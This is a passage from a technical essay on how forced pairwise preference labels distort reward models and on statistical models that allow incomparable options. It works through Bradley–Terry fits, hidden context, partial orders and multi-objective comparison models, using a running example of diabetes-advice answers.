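| She cannot rank them | Picks A+ | Declines both times |
| She lacks a relevant fact | Picks A+ | Declines both times until she learns it |
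| She is avoiding the work | Declines | Declines both times |

The middle column serves the same purpose as the single-headset menus, since an attentive annotator has no reason to decline there. A lack of information looks the same as a gap at first, and Drago and colleagues note that developers usually discard both kinds of answer. A developer could separate them by giving the annotator the missing information and asking again.

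Single judgments would still be noisy, but the developer would not have to show anyone the same texts 20 times. Each annotator could judge many sets of four answers on different subjects, and the developer could compare how often she declines in each column. To measure the effect of pay, the developer could also require a randomly chosen half of the annotators to explain every judgment in a sentence, including picks. If declining became much rarer in that half, many of the original refusals were probably attempts to save effort.

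## What forced labels do to reward models and trained systems

A developer who never runs such a test will train on the picks as they are. Suppose the diabetes judge compares A, A+ and B many times and must always pick one of the two answers shown. She picks A+ over A 95% of the time and presses the wrong button the other 5%. Whenever B is in the pair, she picks at random. The developer collects equal numbers of picks for each pair and fits one score to each answer.

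### The best single scores for a torn judge

The usual method looks for the scores that make the recorded picks as probable as possible. For one pair, let $p$ be the share of picks that went to the first answer, and let $d$ be the first answer's score minus the second's. The pair then adds

$$-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

to the loss. Raising the first answer's score slightly changes this amount at the rate $\sigma(d)-p$, which is the predicted share of wins minus the recorded share. At the best fit, these rates cancel for every answer. The wins that the model predicts for an answer, added up over its opponents, must therefore equal the wins in the data:

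$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & \sigma(s_A-s_B)+\sigma(s_A-s_{A+})=0.50+0.05=0.55\\
\text{B:}\quad & \sigma(s_B-s_A)+\sigma(s_B-s_{A+})=0.50+0.50=1.00\\
\text{A+:}\quad & \sigma(s_{A+}-s_B)+\sigma(s_{A+}-s_A)=0.50+0.95=1.45
\end{aligned}$$

Only differences between scores matter, so we can set $s_B=0$. Since $\sigma(-x)=1-\sigma(x)$, the equation for B holds only if A and A+ lie equally far from B on opposite sides. If that distance is $t$, the equation for A+ becomes

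$$\sigma(t)+\sigma(2t)=1.45.$$

The left side rises with $t$, from 1.41 at $t=0.6$ to 1.47 at $t=0.7$, and reaches 1.45 at about $t=0.66$. The scores are therefore about −0.66 for A, 0 for B and 0.66 for A+.

| Comparison | Her picks | Prediction from the best scores |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% |

The fitted model is wrong about all three pairs. More data would not help, because the calculation already uses her exact frequencies.

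Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley–Terry training always produces this kind of compromise when no scores fit. The training minimises the average mismatch between predicted and recorded shares, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. The developer's choice of pairs therefore affects the result, so collecting A+ against A more or less often than each of the other two pairs can change the scores.

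| Picks for A+ against A, relative to each other pair | Predicted: A+ over A | Predicted: A+ over B |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 57% | 54% |
| Equally many | 79% | 66% |
| Ten times as many | 92% | 78% |

If the developer collects more labels for the comparison she is sure about, the model predicts that one almost correctly but makes stronger false predictions about the other two.

A real reward model computes its scores from the text, so it also carries the error over to answers she never saw. Suppose it measures accuracy and kindness and adds them up with fixed weights. A+ has one more point of accuracy than A, so a point of accuracy adds 1.33 to the score. B scores 0.66 more than A with three fewer points of accuracy and five more of kindness, so a point of kindness adds (3 × 1.33 + 0.66)/5, or about 0.93. Accuracy then has 59% of the total weight. Her own weight was anywhere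 between 50% and 70%, but the reward model applies its single figure everywhere. If one answer has 10 points of accuracy and none of kindness, and another has 1 of accuracy and 10 of kindness, the model predicts that she will pick the first 93% of the time. She cannot rank them, because the first is better only if accuracy gets more than about 53% of the weight, which is within her range.

DPO with $\beta=0.1$ would magnify the gap, so a model that was equally likely to send A+ or B would end up favouring A+ by about 750 to one. That does this judge little harm, since she prefers no other option to A+. But the model would almost never send B, although she never judged it worse.

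### What well-chosen forced picks can still reveal

The developer could have noticed the problem before fitting any scores. Pukdee and colleagues show that a set of picks fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly when each answer can be assigned a positive number so that the odds of picking one answer over another equal the ratio of their numbers. The odds of A+ over A should therefore equal the odds of A+ over B times the odds of B over A. In her picks, that product is 1 × 1 = 1, but the recorded odds of A+ over A are 19 to 1.

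This is the small-improvement test in terms of odds. If she splits evenly between A and B because they are equally good, she should pick A+ over B as often as she picks it over A, which is 95% of the time. A developer could easily tell 95% from 50% by collecting 20 forced picks between answers like A+ and B, and treating 15 or more wins for A+ as a sign of preference. This rule would be wrong about 2% of the time for a judge who tosses a coin, and almost never for one who picks A+ 95% of the time.

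A developer can even use forced picks to measure how wide the diabetes judge's range of weights is. The developer holds one answer's kindness at 3, raises its accuracy in small steps from 5 to 10, and compares it with B each time. A judge with an exact weight and some noise will pick the changing answer more often at every step. The diabetes judge will pick B at first, toss a coin when the changing answer's accuracy is between about 6.1 and 9, and pick that answer above 9. The two ends of the coin-toss range correspond to accuracy weights of 70% and 50%.

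These tests work only if the same person makes many picks and chooses at random, with equal odds, whenever she can't compare two answers. If she always picks the kinder answer in those cases, her picks will match those of a judge who gives accuracy exactly 50% of the weight, and no forced query about accuracy and kindness can distinguish her from that judge.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

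The equations for A, B and A+ also describe how a reward model combines picks that people made for different reasons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a pick but is missing from the reward model's input. It could be the annotator's identity, her instructions, or a passing error of judgement.

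They give the example of a company that trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions, using its customers' picks. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer answers about something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. To put numbers on this, suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 units per customer on average, but answers that mention it lose 80% of the comparisons. The hidden context here is the customers' incomes. An "incomparable" button wouldn't help, because every customer has a clear preference.

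Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough picks spread evenly over all pairs, the fitted scores rank options by their Borda count, which they define as an option's average chance of beating the others. The equations above show that, at the best fit, an option's predicted wins equal its recorded wins. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted chance against every opponent, so its predicted wins are higher in total. Ranking by score is therefore the same as ranking by total wins, which for the diabetes answers are 0.55, 1.00 and 1.45.

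The paper does not discuss incomparable options, but its proof uses only how often the judge picks each answer, so it also covers a judge who tosses a coin between two answers, A and B, that she can't compare. The proof has an odd consequence for her if the developer adds two weaker versions of one of the answers to the data. Suppose she picks the better of any two versions of the same answer 95% of the time, and still tosses a coin between any version of A and any version of B.

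| Answers in the data | Total wins for A+ | Total wins for B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A+ and B | 1.45 | 1.00 | A+ |
| The same, and two weaker versions of A | 3.35 | 2.00 | A+ |
| The same, and two weaker versions of B | 2.45 | 2.90 | B |

Her preferences are the same in all three rows, but the reward model ranks either A+ or B first depending on how many poor answers of each kind the developer included. It ranks A+ above A in every row because A+ beats A and does just as well against every other answer.

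Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a single score still ranks options by their average value if the hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every option. They also show that without some such assumption, no method can reliably recover that ranking from picks alone, even with unlimited data. Whitfill and Slocum's result about missing intensity is similar. A Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport, because someone can help her favourite by voting against its strongest rival, even in comparisons where she prefers the rival.

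Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested trained reward models. In Anthropic's assistant data, annotators compared some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each part and a third on both, without indicating in the combined data which criterion each annotator had used. They then ran the models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One response in each pair was safe, and the other gave the harmful help.

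| Training data | Scored the harmful response higher | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

This is evidence that merging two standards into one score can do damage. However, the conflict came from the developer's two sets of instructions, and no annotator had to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness in a single choice. An annotator torn between the two standards, who followed one on some pairs and the other on the rest, would produce similar data, but the experiment did not include such annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues also did not train a chatbot with their reward models.

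Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a spread of possible scores instead of a single number. The spread was wider for the model trained on both kinds of label, so the method can detect that something is missing from the data. A developer can then rank each answer by a score near the bottom of its spread, which penalises answers that do badly on one of the standards. For one version of the method, this reduced the share of harmful responses that scored higher than harmless ones from 32.1% to 13.4%, without making the model less accurate about helpfulness.

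The version that uses normal distributions could almost fit the judge's three verdicts by giving B an enormous spread. B's comparisons with A and A+ would then be nearly even, while A+ would still beat A 95% of the time. This fit also fails once the correction that turns B into B+ is included. If B+ must beat B 95% of the time, the model has to predict a win rate of at least 88% for either A+ over B or B+ over A. It treats the two answers' scores as independent draws, so it can't represent that the same weights favour both versions of A.

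### One person with several priorities

Flanigan and Si place the conflict inside one person. In their model, each of her priorities has a weight and contributes evidence for one option or the other. The model keeps the amount of evidence for each option, whereas most models keep only the difference. If the two amounts add up to too little, she is indifferent. If their total is large enough but the difference between them is small compared with it, she is conflicted.

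Suppose the diabetes judge weights accuracy at 60% and kindness at 40%, with both qualities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. She is indifferent if the total evidence is below 0.05, and conflicted if the difference is less than a quarter of the total.

| Comparison | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | Total | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | A+ is better |
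| A and B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.02 | Conflict |
| A+ and B | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.04 | Conflict |

She passes the small-improvement test for incomparability even though her weights are exact. The difference between A+ and B is smaller than that between A+ and A, and far more evidence counts against it.

To check that people hesitate over forced comparisons, Flanigan and Si reread transcripts from an earlier study in which 20 people talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen of them showed some sign of indecision, such as arguing back and forth or saying the choice was hard, and eight did so on at least two choices. Arguing back and forth can end in a firm decision, so these counts probably overstate how many people were still torn when they chose.

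Flanigan and Si then simulated the effect on learning. A program asked a simulated person to choose between candidates described by five features and tried to learn how much weight she gave each one. The program assumed that she followed the Bradley–Terry model, but whenever she was conflicted or indifferent, she chose in one of three other ways. The table gives averages over 40 sets of weights. Each loss is a share of the gap in value between the best and worst candidates.

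| How she settled hard comparisons | Average loss | Loss in the worst possible case |
|---|---|---|
| By tossing a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| By her most important priority that gave a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| By picking the candidate more like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, but the choices based on them were usually almost as good as the best available. The average losses therefore give some support to forced choice, but the worst cases and the last row of the table are more troubling. Unlike coin tosses, a habit pushes the weights in a consistent direction. In 35 of the 40 runs, the program gave too much weight to the features that the person shared with the candidates she favoured.

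These losses are measured against the best candidate, defined as the one with the highest weighted total under the simulated person's exact weights. Flanigan and Si say they do not claim that a conflicted person prefers that candidate. The simulation therefore measures the loss from forced picks for someone who has a complete ranking but cannot always see it. It leaves out people with a range of weights, for whom several candidates may be equally defensible.

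The program learned much faster when the person could say that she was undecided. At moderate levels of indecision, its average loss after 25 questions was 0.03% when she could say so and 1.8% when the program discarded her undecided answers. When she had to choose, the loss was 1.2%, even though her hesitation really was Bradley–Terry noise, the case most favourable to forcing. An undecided answer helps because it shows that the evidence on the two sides is nearly balanced or scarce, and either fact narrows down the weights. Forced picks did better only when indecision was most common.

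Separating conflict from indifference barely changed the speed of learning. That is the best evidence so far against giving annotators two extra buttons, though it comes from people with exact weights. For such people, "undecided" only helps to locate those weights, whereas the diabetes judge's "incomparable" label means that there are no exact weights to find. Flanigan and Si also warn that real people might use the button to avoid effort, and that the gains might shrink if a program chose its questions less carefully.

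### When the question leaves out the rest of the rule

The worst failures in Flanigan and Si's paper arise because some priorities concern a whole decision rule, meaning everything a system does across all cases. A question about one case cannot capture such priorities, even if the person answering it does not hesitate.

Suppose a rule must give one good to either Ann or Ben in each of two equally common cases. A person wants Ann to get 55% of the goods and Ben 45%. For this person, a rule's loss is the sum of the squared differences between the actual shares and these targets.

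| Rule | Loss |
|---|---|
| One good each | 0.005 |
| Both to Ann | 0.405 |
| Both to Ben | 0.605 |

A developer asks a person who should get the first of two goods, without saying where the second will go. If the second goes to Ben, giving the first to Ann improves the score by 0.60. If the second goes to Ann, giving the first to Ben improves it by 0.40. Averaging over the two possibilities, she picks Ann, and she picks Ann for the second good for the same reason. A standard learner fits these picks perfectly by giving Ann everything, although the person wanted a nearly even split. As her target shares approach 50% each, the learned rule's score approaches that of the worst possible rule.

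If she cares only about equality, the two possibilities cancel out exactly and her picks don't reflect that concern at all. If she gives equality 90% of the weight and favouring her relative Ann 10%, her picks reflect only the 10%. The learned rule then gives Ann both goods. By her own weights, that outcome is worth 0.10, while an even split would be worth 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that no learner could discover her concern for equality from any number of questions of this kind.

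They offer these as small constructed examples and do not train a system that fails in this way. An "incomparable" button would not fix the problem, because even if she pressed it, the developer would still not know that her answer depends on the other good. They suggest asking people what their priorities are and interpreting their picks in that light.

### Whether models copy how annotators settle conflicts

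In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how often principles conflict in real preference data and whether trained models settle the conflicts as annotators did. They used the harmlessness part of Anthropic's assistant data and a safety dataset from Peking University (PKU). They had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o compare each pair of responses on 21 principles, such as being helpful or avoiding racism and sexism, and judge whether one response better followed each principle or neither clearly did.

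At least two principles favoured different responses in 15% to 20% of pairs. In the rest, all the principles that favoured a response favoured the same one, or none favoured either. Annotators may have been torn more or less often than this, because a single principle out of 21 is enough to create a conflict, even if most people might dismiss it at once, and annotators may also have cared about things that the list omits. When the principles agreed, the annotators' labels went against them 28.9% of the time in the Anthropic data and 14.4% in the PKU data. Some of those labels may be careless, and others may reflect sensible judgements that GPT-4o or the list missed.

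Buyl and colleagues counted how often annotators chose the response that each principle favoured when it conflicted with another. They turned these counts into a priority score for each principle, using the same S-shaped function as the Bradley–Terry model. In the Anthropic data, annotators didn't side with any one principle in every conflict. The researchers then calculated priority scores from trained models' choices in the same way. The table shows the percentage of principle pairs that each model ranked differently from the human annotators, where 0% means the rankings are identical and a random ranking would give about 50%.

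| Model | Anthropic data | PKU data |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model built on Llama-3 8B | 14% | 16% |
| Reward model built on Mistral-7B | 21% | 16% |
| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 69% | 51% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 71% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B before RLHF | 39% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 44% | 48% |

The reward models copied the annotators' priorities fairly well, but the language models trained on those reward models did not, and were no closer to those priorities after training than before. The changes in the language models were all smaller than their standard errors, which were about 4 to 8 points.

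The result for reward models is more reliable, because a reward model's score directly determines which response it favours. For the language models, Buyl and colleagues put both responses into a prompt and asked which was better. RLHF trains a model to write better responses, which does not necessarily make it better at judging responses written by others. Some results also suggest that the small models could not do the task. When the principles agreed with one another, Llama-3 went against them 67% of the time on the Anthropic data, which is worse than guessing. Mistral did so 9% of the time on the Anthropic data but 60% on the PKU data. Studying the responses these models write might have shown that they followed the annotators more closely.

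The reward models' success suggests that forced picks carry usable information about how annotators trade principles against each other. It also means that a habit annotators fall back on when they are stuck will pass into the reward model along with their considered judgements. Buyl and colleagues did not record who was stuck, so their data cannot separate habit from judgement.

### Whether language models recognise an undetermined preference

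A system trained on data in which every pair has a winner might learn to treat every question about preferences as having an answer. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do this by giving them a person's preferences and asking questions that those preferences either settled or left open. For example, a model told that a person prefers A+ to A and B+ to B should answer that it cannot determine whether the person prefers A+ to B.

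The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and OSS-120B, an openly available model. When the models could answer freely, they were much less accurate on open questions than on settled ones, and in several settings they got almost none of the open ones right. The gap hardly changed when the researchers gave credit to responses that picked an answer but stated the assumption behind it. Newer models have since come out and may do better.

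The errors followed patterns. Suppose someone ranks apples above pears, pears above plums, and plums above figs. Her ranking does not settle whether she would rather have an apple and a fig or a pear and a plum. In cases like this, all four models nearly always chose the bundle with the single best item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. Their answers usually didn't identify this as an assumption.

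The models made different errors when the preferences were given as a partial order. To tell whether someone prefers one item to another, a model must look for a chain of stated preferences that connects them. Gemini and Claude often said one item was preferred when there was no chain, for instance by counting how many other items each was preferred to. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often stopped searching too early and called two items incomparable when a chain existed. A model that recognises most incomparable pairs may therefore be stopping its searches too early, so a test needs to include comparable pairs as well.

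Hosseini and colleagues then added the multiple-choice answer "there is not enough information to decide". The models chose it more often on open questions, by an amount that varied with the task. On partial orders, Gemini became better at recognising incomparable pairs, but Claude began to choose the option even for pairs that the stated preferences settled. The option lets a model indicate that it cannot tell, but also lets it avoid working out an answer. Survey researchers found the same problem when they offered people a "no opinion" option.

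Other remedies did not reliably work. Worked examples and instructions not to make assumptions left the models poorly calibrated. When the models could write and run programs, they stopped making errors on long lists of settled preferences. But they were always wrong on open questions about bundles and rankings, because they wrote the assumption into the program.

This matters for developers who use language models as annotators. A model labeling the diabetes pairs may pick winners by some fixed rule and apply that rule to thousands of prompts. If developers add an "incomparable" option to its instructions, the resulting labels could mean different things for different models. But Hosseini and colleagues asked models to reason about preferences someone else had stated, and a model that fails at this might still judge two answers sensibly after reading them.

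Their results also do not show that forced labels caused the failures. The four models differ in many ways besides their preference data, and the researchers did not compare models trained with and without forced picks. The failures could also come from ordinary training text, which contains more confident answers than admissions that a question has no answer.

### Harms in theory and in trained systems

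The evidence for each kind of harm is of a different quality.

| Effect | Where researchers have shown it |
|---|---|
| One score per answer misstates a torn judge's picks and ranks pairs she cannot | Mathematics only |
| Picks about single cases hide priorities about the whole rule | Mathematics only |
| Habits used to settle hard choices distort the learned weights | Simulated people |
| Labels made to different standards lead one score to favour some harmful responses | Trained reward models, with the conflict between annotators' instructions |
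| Forced winners on near-ties make DPO work less well | Trained language models, in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, with ties inferred from scores |
| Models pick a winner when preferences are undetermined | Trained language models, with no known link to forced labels |

None of these studies trained two chatbots on the same pairs of answers, one with forced picks and the other with labels from people who could also call a pair incomparable. We therefore don't know how much worse forced labels make a deployed system. A test of average quality might find no difference between the two chatbots, since the average losses in Flanigan and Si's simulations were only 0.5% to 2.6%. The comparison would need to focus on prompts where accuracy and kindness, or helpfulness and safety, conflict sharply, because a model that relies on a single exact weight can make confident but wrong predictions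 there.

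## Models that accept incomparability, and what they cost

To avoid those errors, a developer needs a model that can leave pairs unranked. Statisticians have built such models for ranked lists, and some work even when people had to rank every item.

### Rankings as completions of a partial order

Jiang and Nicholls (2024), in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data*, treat each list as a completion of an underlying partial order, which means the list keeps every relation in the partial order and also puts the unranked pairs in some order. Their example is a university department, where one person ranks above another if she can direct that person's work. The Head directs everyone. The Deputy Head directs a lecturer, who directs a student. The Academic Administrator also directs the student, but she has no authority over the Deputy Head or the lecturer,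 and they have none over her.

If the five of them queue by authority, three queues are possible:

- Head, Administrator, Deputy Head, lecturer, student
- Head, Deputy Head, Administrator, lecturer, student
- Head, Deputy Head, lecturer, Administrator, student

In the simplest version of the model, each queue is equally likely. Jiang and Nicholls stress that there is no order between the Deputy Head and the Administrator, rather than an unknown one.

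The diabetes answers A, A+ and B also have three completions, because A+ must come before A, while B can go first, in the middle or last. An annotator who ranks all three at once cannot produce a cycle, as she could by judging pairs, but her rankings can appear to favour A+ over B. A+ comes before B in two of the three completions, so if she is equally likely to give any of them, she will rank A+ above B two times in three. If she saw only A+ and B, she would put each first half the time. OpenAI split its InstructGPT rankings into pairs, so a labeler's pairs could have favoured A+ over B even though she had no preference between them.

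If the lists contain no errors, an analyst can recover the partial order by keeping only the relations that appear in every list. For A, A+ and B, she needs at least one list with B first and one with B last. The chance of missing at least one of these is about 26% after five lists and 3.5% after ten.

A single mistaken list with A ahead of A+ would make this method drop the only relation the judge is sure of. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that allows for such mistakes. At each place in the list, with probability $p$, the next item is drawn at random from those remaining, regardless of the partial order. With $p$ at 10%, the model predicts that the judge picks A+ over A 95% of the time and splits evenly whenever B is in the pair, a pattern that no Bradley–Terry scores could fit.

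Forced data can therefore reveal gaps, though again only if people choose at random when they are stuck.

Jiang and Nicholls also allow ties, which they distinguish from incomparability. In one of their examples, two generals are tied because they have the same title. Tied items must have the same relations to everything else, which is close to Eliaz and Ok's criterion for indifference. Jiang and Nicholls applied the model to lists of bishops who witnessed twelfth-century legal documents, and it fitted better than well-known models that allow only total orders.

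Li and colleagues give each item several hidden scores and rank one item above another only if it is higher on all of them. The same unanimity rule represents the diabetes judge with two utility functions. With one score per item, the model reduces to Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. Each person also has her own partial order, which the model pulls towards a shared one. This separates pairs that one person leaves unranked from pairs that people rank differently, which pooled choices mix. The new models predicted better than existing ones on several datasets, including comparisons of sounds by 46 people.

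Li and colleagues point out that a partial order may fit better even when a complete ranking is justified, because a partial order can describe the data more simply. A better fit therefore does not prove that those 46 people found any sounds incomparable.

These models also take a lot of computation to fit. To calculate how likely a list is, an analyst has to count all the full rankings consistent with a partial order, and nobody knows a fast general method for doing this. Li and colleagues put the practical limit at about 40 items. For longer lists, they use a different model that builds each list by repeatedly choosing among the items that no remaining item beats. This model doesn't require counting the rankings.

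For a chatbot, a more serious problem is that new answers appear all the time. Li and colleagues' model can use an item's measured features, but those features shift all of the item's hidden scores by the same amount. They could help predict that a new answer is good overall, but not that it is more accurate and less kind than another, which a reward model would need to predict.

### Calling close options incomparable

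Other models accept an undecided answer with little added complexity by treating it as a sign that the two items are close. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *A Margin-based MLE for Crowdsourced Partial Ranking*, study comparisons made by many online workers, such as which of two faces is smiling more. They call two items incomparable if the items are too similar to rank. Each item has one score, and $i$ ranks above $j$ only if its score is higher by more than a margin $\lambda$. With logistic noise, this is the threshold model of Rao and Kupper.

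The loss is strictly convex in the scores and the margin together, and the method works even when people have compared only some of the pairs. But it doesn't distinguish options that are close in value from options that are incomparable. Like any method that uses a threshold on a single scale, it cannot reproduce the diabetes judge's verdicts on A, A+, B and B+.

Xu and colleagues recognize that people decline to choose for different reasons. They describe a website, All Our Ideas, where voters who press "I can't decide" can add that they like both ideas, like neither, think the two are the same, or don't know enough. Xu and colleagues' model has only one undecided label, so it cannot use these explanations.

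In an older scheme, from Chebotarev and Shamis's *Preference fusion when the number of alternatives exceeds two*, a judge may call either option better, call them equivalent, or decline to report an opinion, which leaves the entry blank. To score every option from these incomplete records, the paper proposes the rule that an option with better results against opponents at least as strong should get a higher score. Suppose the diabetes judge reports only that A+ beats A and B+ beats B. A+ has a win and B has a loss, so the rule requires A+ to score above B. By the same reasoning, B+ must score above A. These are sensible guesses if she has not read the other pairs, but they contradict her if she has read them and cannot rank them.

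### Four answers and several objectives

Drago and colleagues build a model in which people can give "incomparable" as a separate answer. They study reinforcement learning from comparisons of trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did, but the mathematics also applies to comparisons of two chatbot responses. Each option has a hidden score on each of $d$ objectives. A person sees two options and gives one of four answers, and the chance of each answer depends only on the differences between the options' scores.

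They constrain such a model only in extreme cases. The most likely answer must be that one option is better if it is far better on every objective, a tie if the options are equal on every objective, and incomparability if one option is far better on some objectives and far worse on the others.

Their multi-objective Bradley–Terry model meets these requirements for suitable parameters. With $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_d$ as the differences, each answer gets a score:

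$$\begin{aligned}
h_{\text{first better}} &= \tfrac12(\delta_1+\dots+\delta_d), & h_{\text{tie}} &= \alpha,\\
h_{\text{second better}} &= -\tfrac12(\delta_1+\dots+\delta_d), & h_{\text{incomparable}} &= \gamma\sqrt{d}\,\operatorname{std}(\delta)+\beta.
\end{aligned}$$

The probability of an answer is $e^{h}$ for that answer divided by the sum of $e^{h}$ over all four answers. The standard deviation, $\operatorname{std}(\delta)$, is large when the options compare very differently on different objectives. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how sensitive the person is to these differences, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how readily she reports a tie or incomparability. With one objective and no incomparable answer, the model reduces to Davidson's model of ties.

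If there are two objectives, with $\gamma=0.5$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0$, and the first option is 3 points better on one and 3 points worse on the other, the differences add up to zero. Preferring either option then scores 0, and a tie scores 0.5. The standard deviation of the differences is 3, so incomparability scores $0.5\times\sqrt2\times3$, or about 2.12. The exponentials of the four scores are 1, 1, 1.65 and 8.34, so the probability of incomparability is 8.34/11.99, or about 70%.

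| Differences | First better | Second better | Tie | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −3) | 8% | 8% | 14% | 70% |
| (3, 3) | 88% | under 1% | 7% | 4% |
| (0, 0) | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| (0.3, −0.3) | 20% | 20% | 34% | 25% |
| (10, −1) | 64% | under 1% | 1% | 35% |

The objectives also conflict in the fourth row, but so slightly that a tie is still the most likely answer. In the last row, a large gain outweighs a small loss, so the model can predict a preference even without Pareto dominance.

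Under this rule, with two objectives and $\beta=0$, "first better" scores higher than "incomparable" exactly when the first option has the higher weighted total at every weight between $\tfrac12-\gamma/\sqrt2$ and $\tfrac12+\gamma/\sqrt2$. At $\gamma=0.5$, that range runs from about 15% to 85%. The model is therefore a noisy version of the unanimity rule, and $\gamma$ sets the width of the person's range of weights.

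The model can also reproduce the diabetes judge's preferences if each point of accuracy is worth 15.3, each point of kindness is worth 10, and $\gamma=0.15$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as before. The range of weights then corresponds to her range of 50% to 70% for accuracy. The model predicts that she prefers A+ to A more than 99% of the time and B+ to B 78% of the time. For each of the four pairs that compare a version of A with a version of B, it predicts "incomparable" more than 99% of the time.

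The standard deviation in the formula measures how far apart the differences are but ignores their signs, so the model can predict that a person will call two options incomparable even when one is better on every objective. Suppose one option is better by 10 on one objective and by 1 on the other. At $\gamma=0.5$, the model gives a 90% chance that the person prefers it. At $\gamma=1$, it gives a 70% chance that she calls the pair incomparable. Drago and colleagues show that limiting $\gamma$ can prevent this. It must stay below about 0.71 for two objectives and between about 0.31 and 0.61 for three. For four or more, no value of $\gamma$ satisfies both this condition and the original requirements.

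### The cost of fitting it

Models of picks and ties have convex losses, but Drago and colleagues prove that no model that meets their requirements can have a convex loss when there are two or more objectives.

In the worked example, the loss for an "incomparable" label, which is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability, is not convex. It is 0.36 at differences of (3, −3) and, by symmetry, at (−3, 3), but 1.54 at the midpoint, (0, 0). A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. An "incomparable" label shows that the objectives conflict but not which option is better on which objective, so training has two good solutions with higher loss between them. In this model, the losses for the other three answers are still convex.

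Training may therefore stop at a local optimum, where no small change improves the fit but a large one would. Drago and colleagues bound how far the learned probabilities can then be from the true ones. One part of the bound roughly halves each time the number of labels quadruples. The other part is proportional to how often the person answers "incomparable", and more data does not reduce it. The bound is a worst case, so a particular training run may do much better. For two objectives, they also give a procedure that finds the best fit by solving many convex problems and comparing the results, but nobody has an efficient procedure for three.

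Losing convexity matters little for neural-network reward models, whose training losses are not convex anyway. The need for more data is a bigger problem. The theory assumes that each objective is a weighted sum of known features. With $k$ features, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward needs comparisons that differ in at least $k$ independent ways, while this model needs at least $k(k+1)/2$, which for ten features means 55 instead of 10.

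Even unlimited labels can't separate a person's sensitivity to conflict from the size of the conflict, because a difference of (3, −3) with $\gamma=0.5$ gives the same predictions as a difference of (6, −6) with $\gamma=0.25$. The developer therefore has to fix $\gamma$ at some value. For two objectives, unlimited labels then determine each option's score on both, up to that choice of scale and the order of the objectives.

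With three objectives, the individual scores are no longer recoverable. Suppose one answer's scores minus another's are (3, 0, 0) on accuracy, kindness and brevity. The first answer is more accurate and equal on the rest, so it Pareto-dominates the second. If the differences are instead (2, 2, −1), the first answer is more accurate and kinder but longer, so neither dominates. Both sets of differences add up to 3 and have the same standard deviation, so the model gives them the same four probabilities. A developer could replace all three objectives with mixtures of them and fit every label equally well.

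The developer can still recover the sum of the objectives, and so can always find the best policy (a rule for how an agent acts) for someone who weights them equally. For two objectives, any policy that is best at some weighting of the learned scores is also best at some weighting of the true ones. For three, this guarantee is exact only near equal weights and approximate elsewhere. Drago and colleagues consider it vacuous for more than three.

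A developer could avoid much of this by asking about each objective separately, as some projects do for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators would then make several judgements for each pair, but the developer would know which answer was kinder. Drago and colleagues instead ask for one judgement per pair, chosen from four possibilities, which is less work for the annotator but gives the developer less information.

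Their model also requires the developer to know the number of objectives. For a self-driving car these might be speed and safety, and the developer would tell annotators to judge on both. A developer who did not know the number could try several and see which predicts new labels best. But finding the smallest number that can explain a partial order is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for large sets of options.

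The model also assumes that people press "incomparable" because the objectives conflict. If annotators sometimes press it to save effort, and do so equally often on every pair, $\beta$ can absorb part of the effect. If they do it mainly on long answers, the fitted model will treat length as a source of conflict. Drago and colleagues test their theory only in a grid world, a simple simulated environment, with two and three objectives. These tests demonstrate the ambiguity between objectives but provide no evidence of how well the model fits people.

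### Whether an optimiser can recognise a hard choice

Some philosophers doubt that a system built to optimise could recognise incomparable options at all. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents cannot, because of how they handle several objectives. (Wang calls such options "incommensurable", but defines the word as "incomparable" is used here.)

Wang divides the methods into two groups. Most often, an agent adds up the objectives with fixed weights and picks the option with the highest total. The planning software in a self-driving car does this when it combines safety, comfort and progress into one score, using weights engineers tuned on test drives. A single score always ranks one option above another or ties them, so it can't represent them as incomparable.

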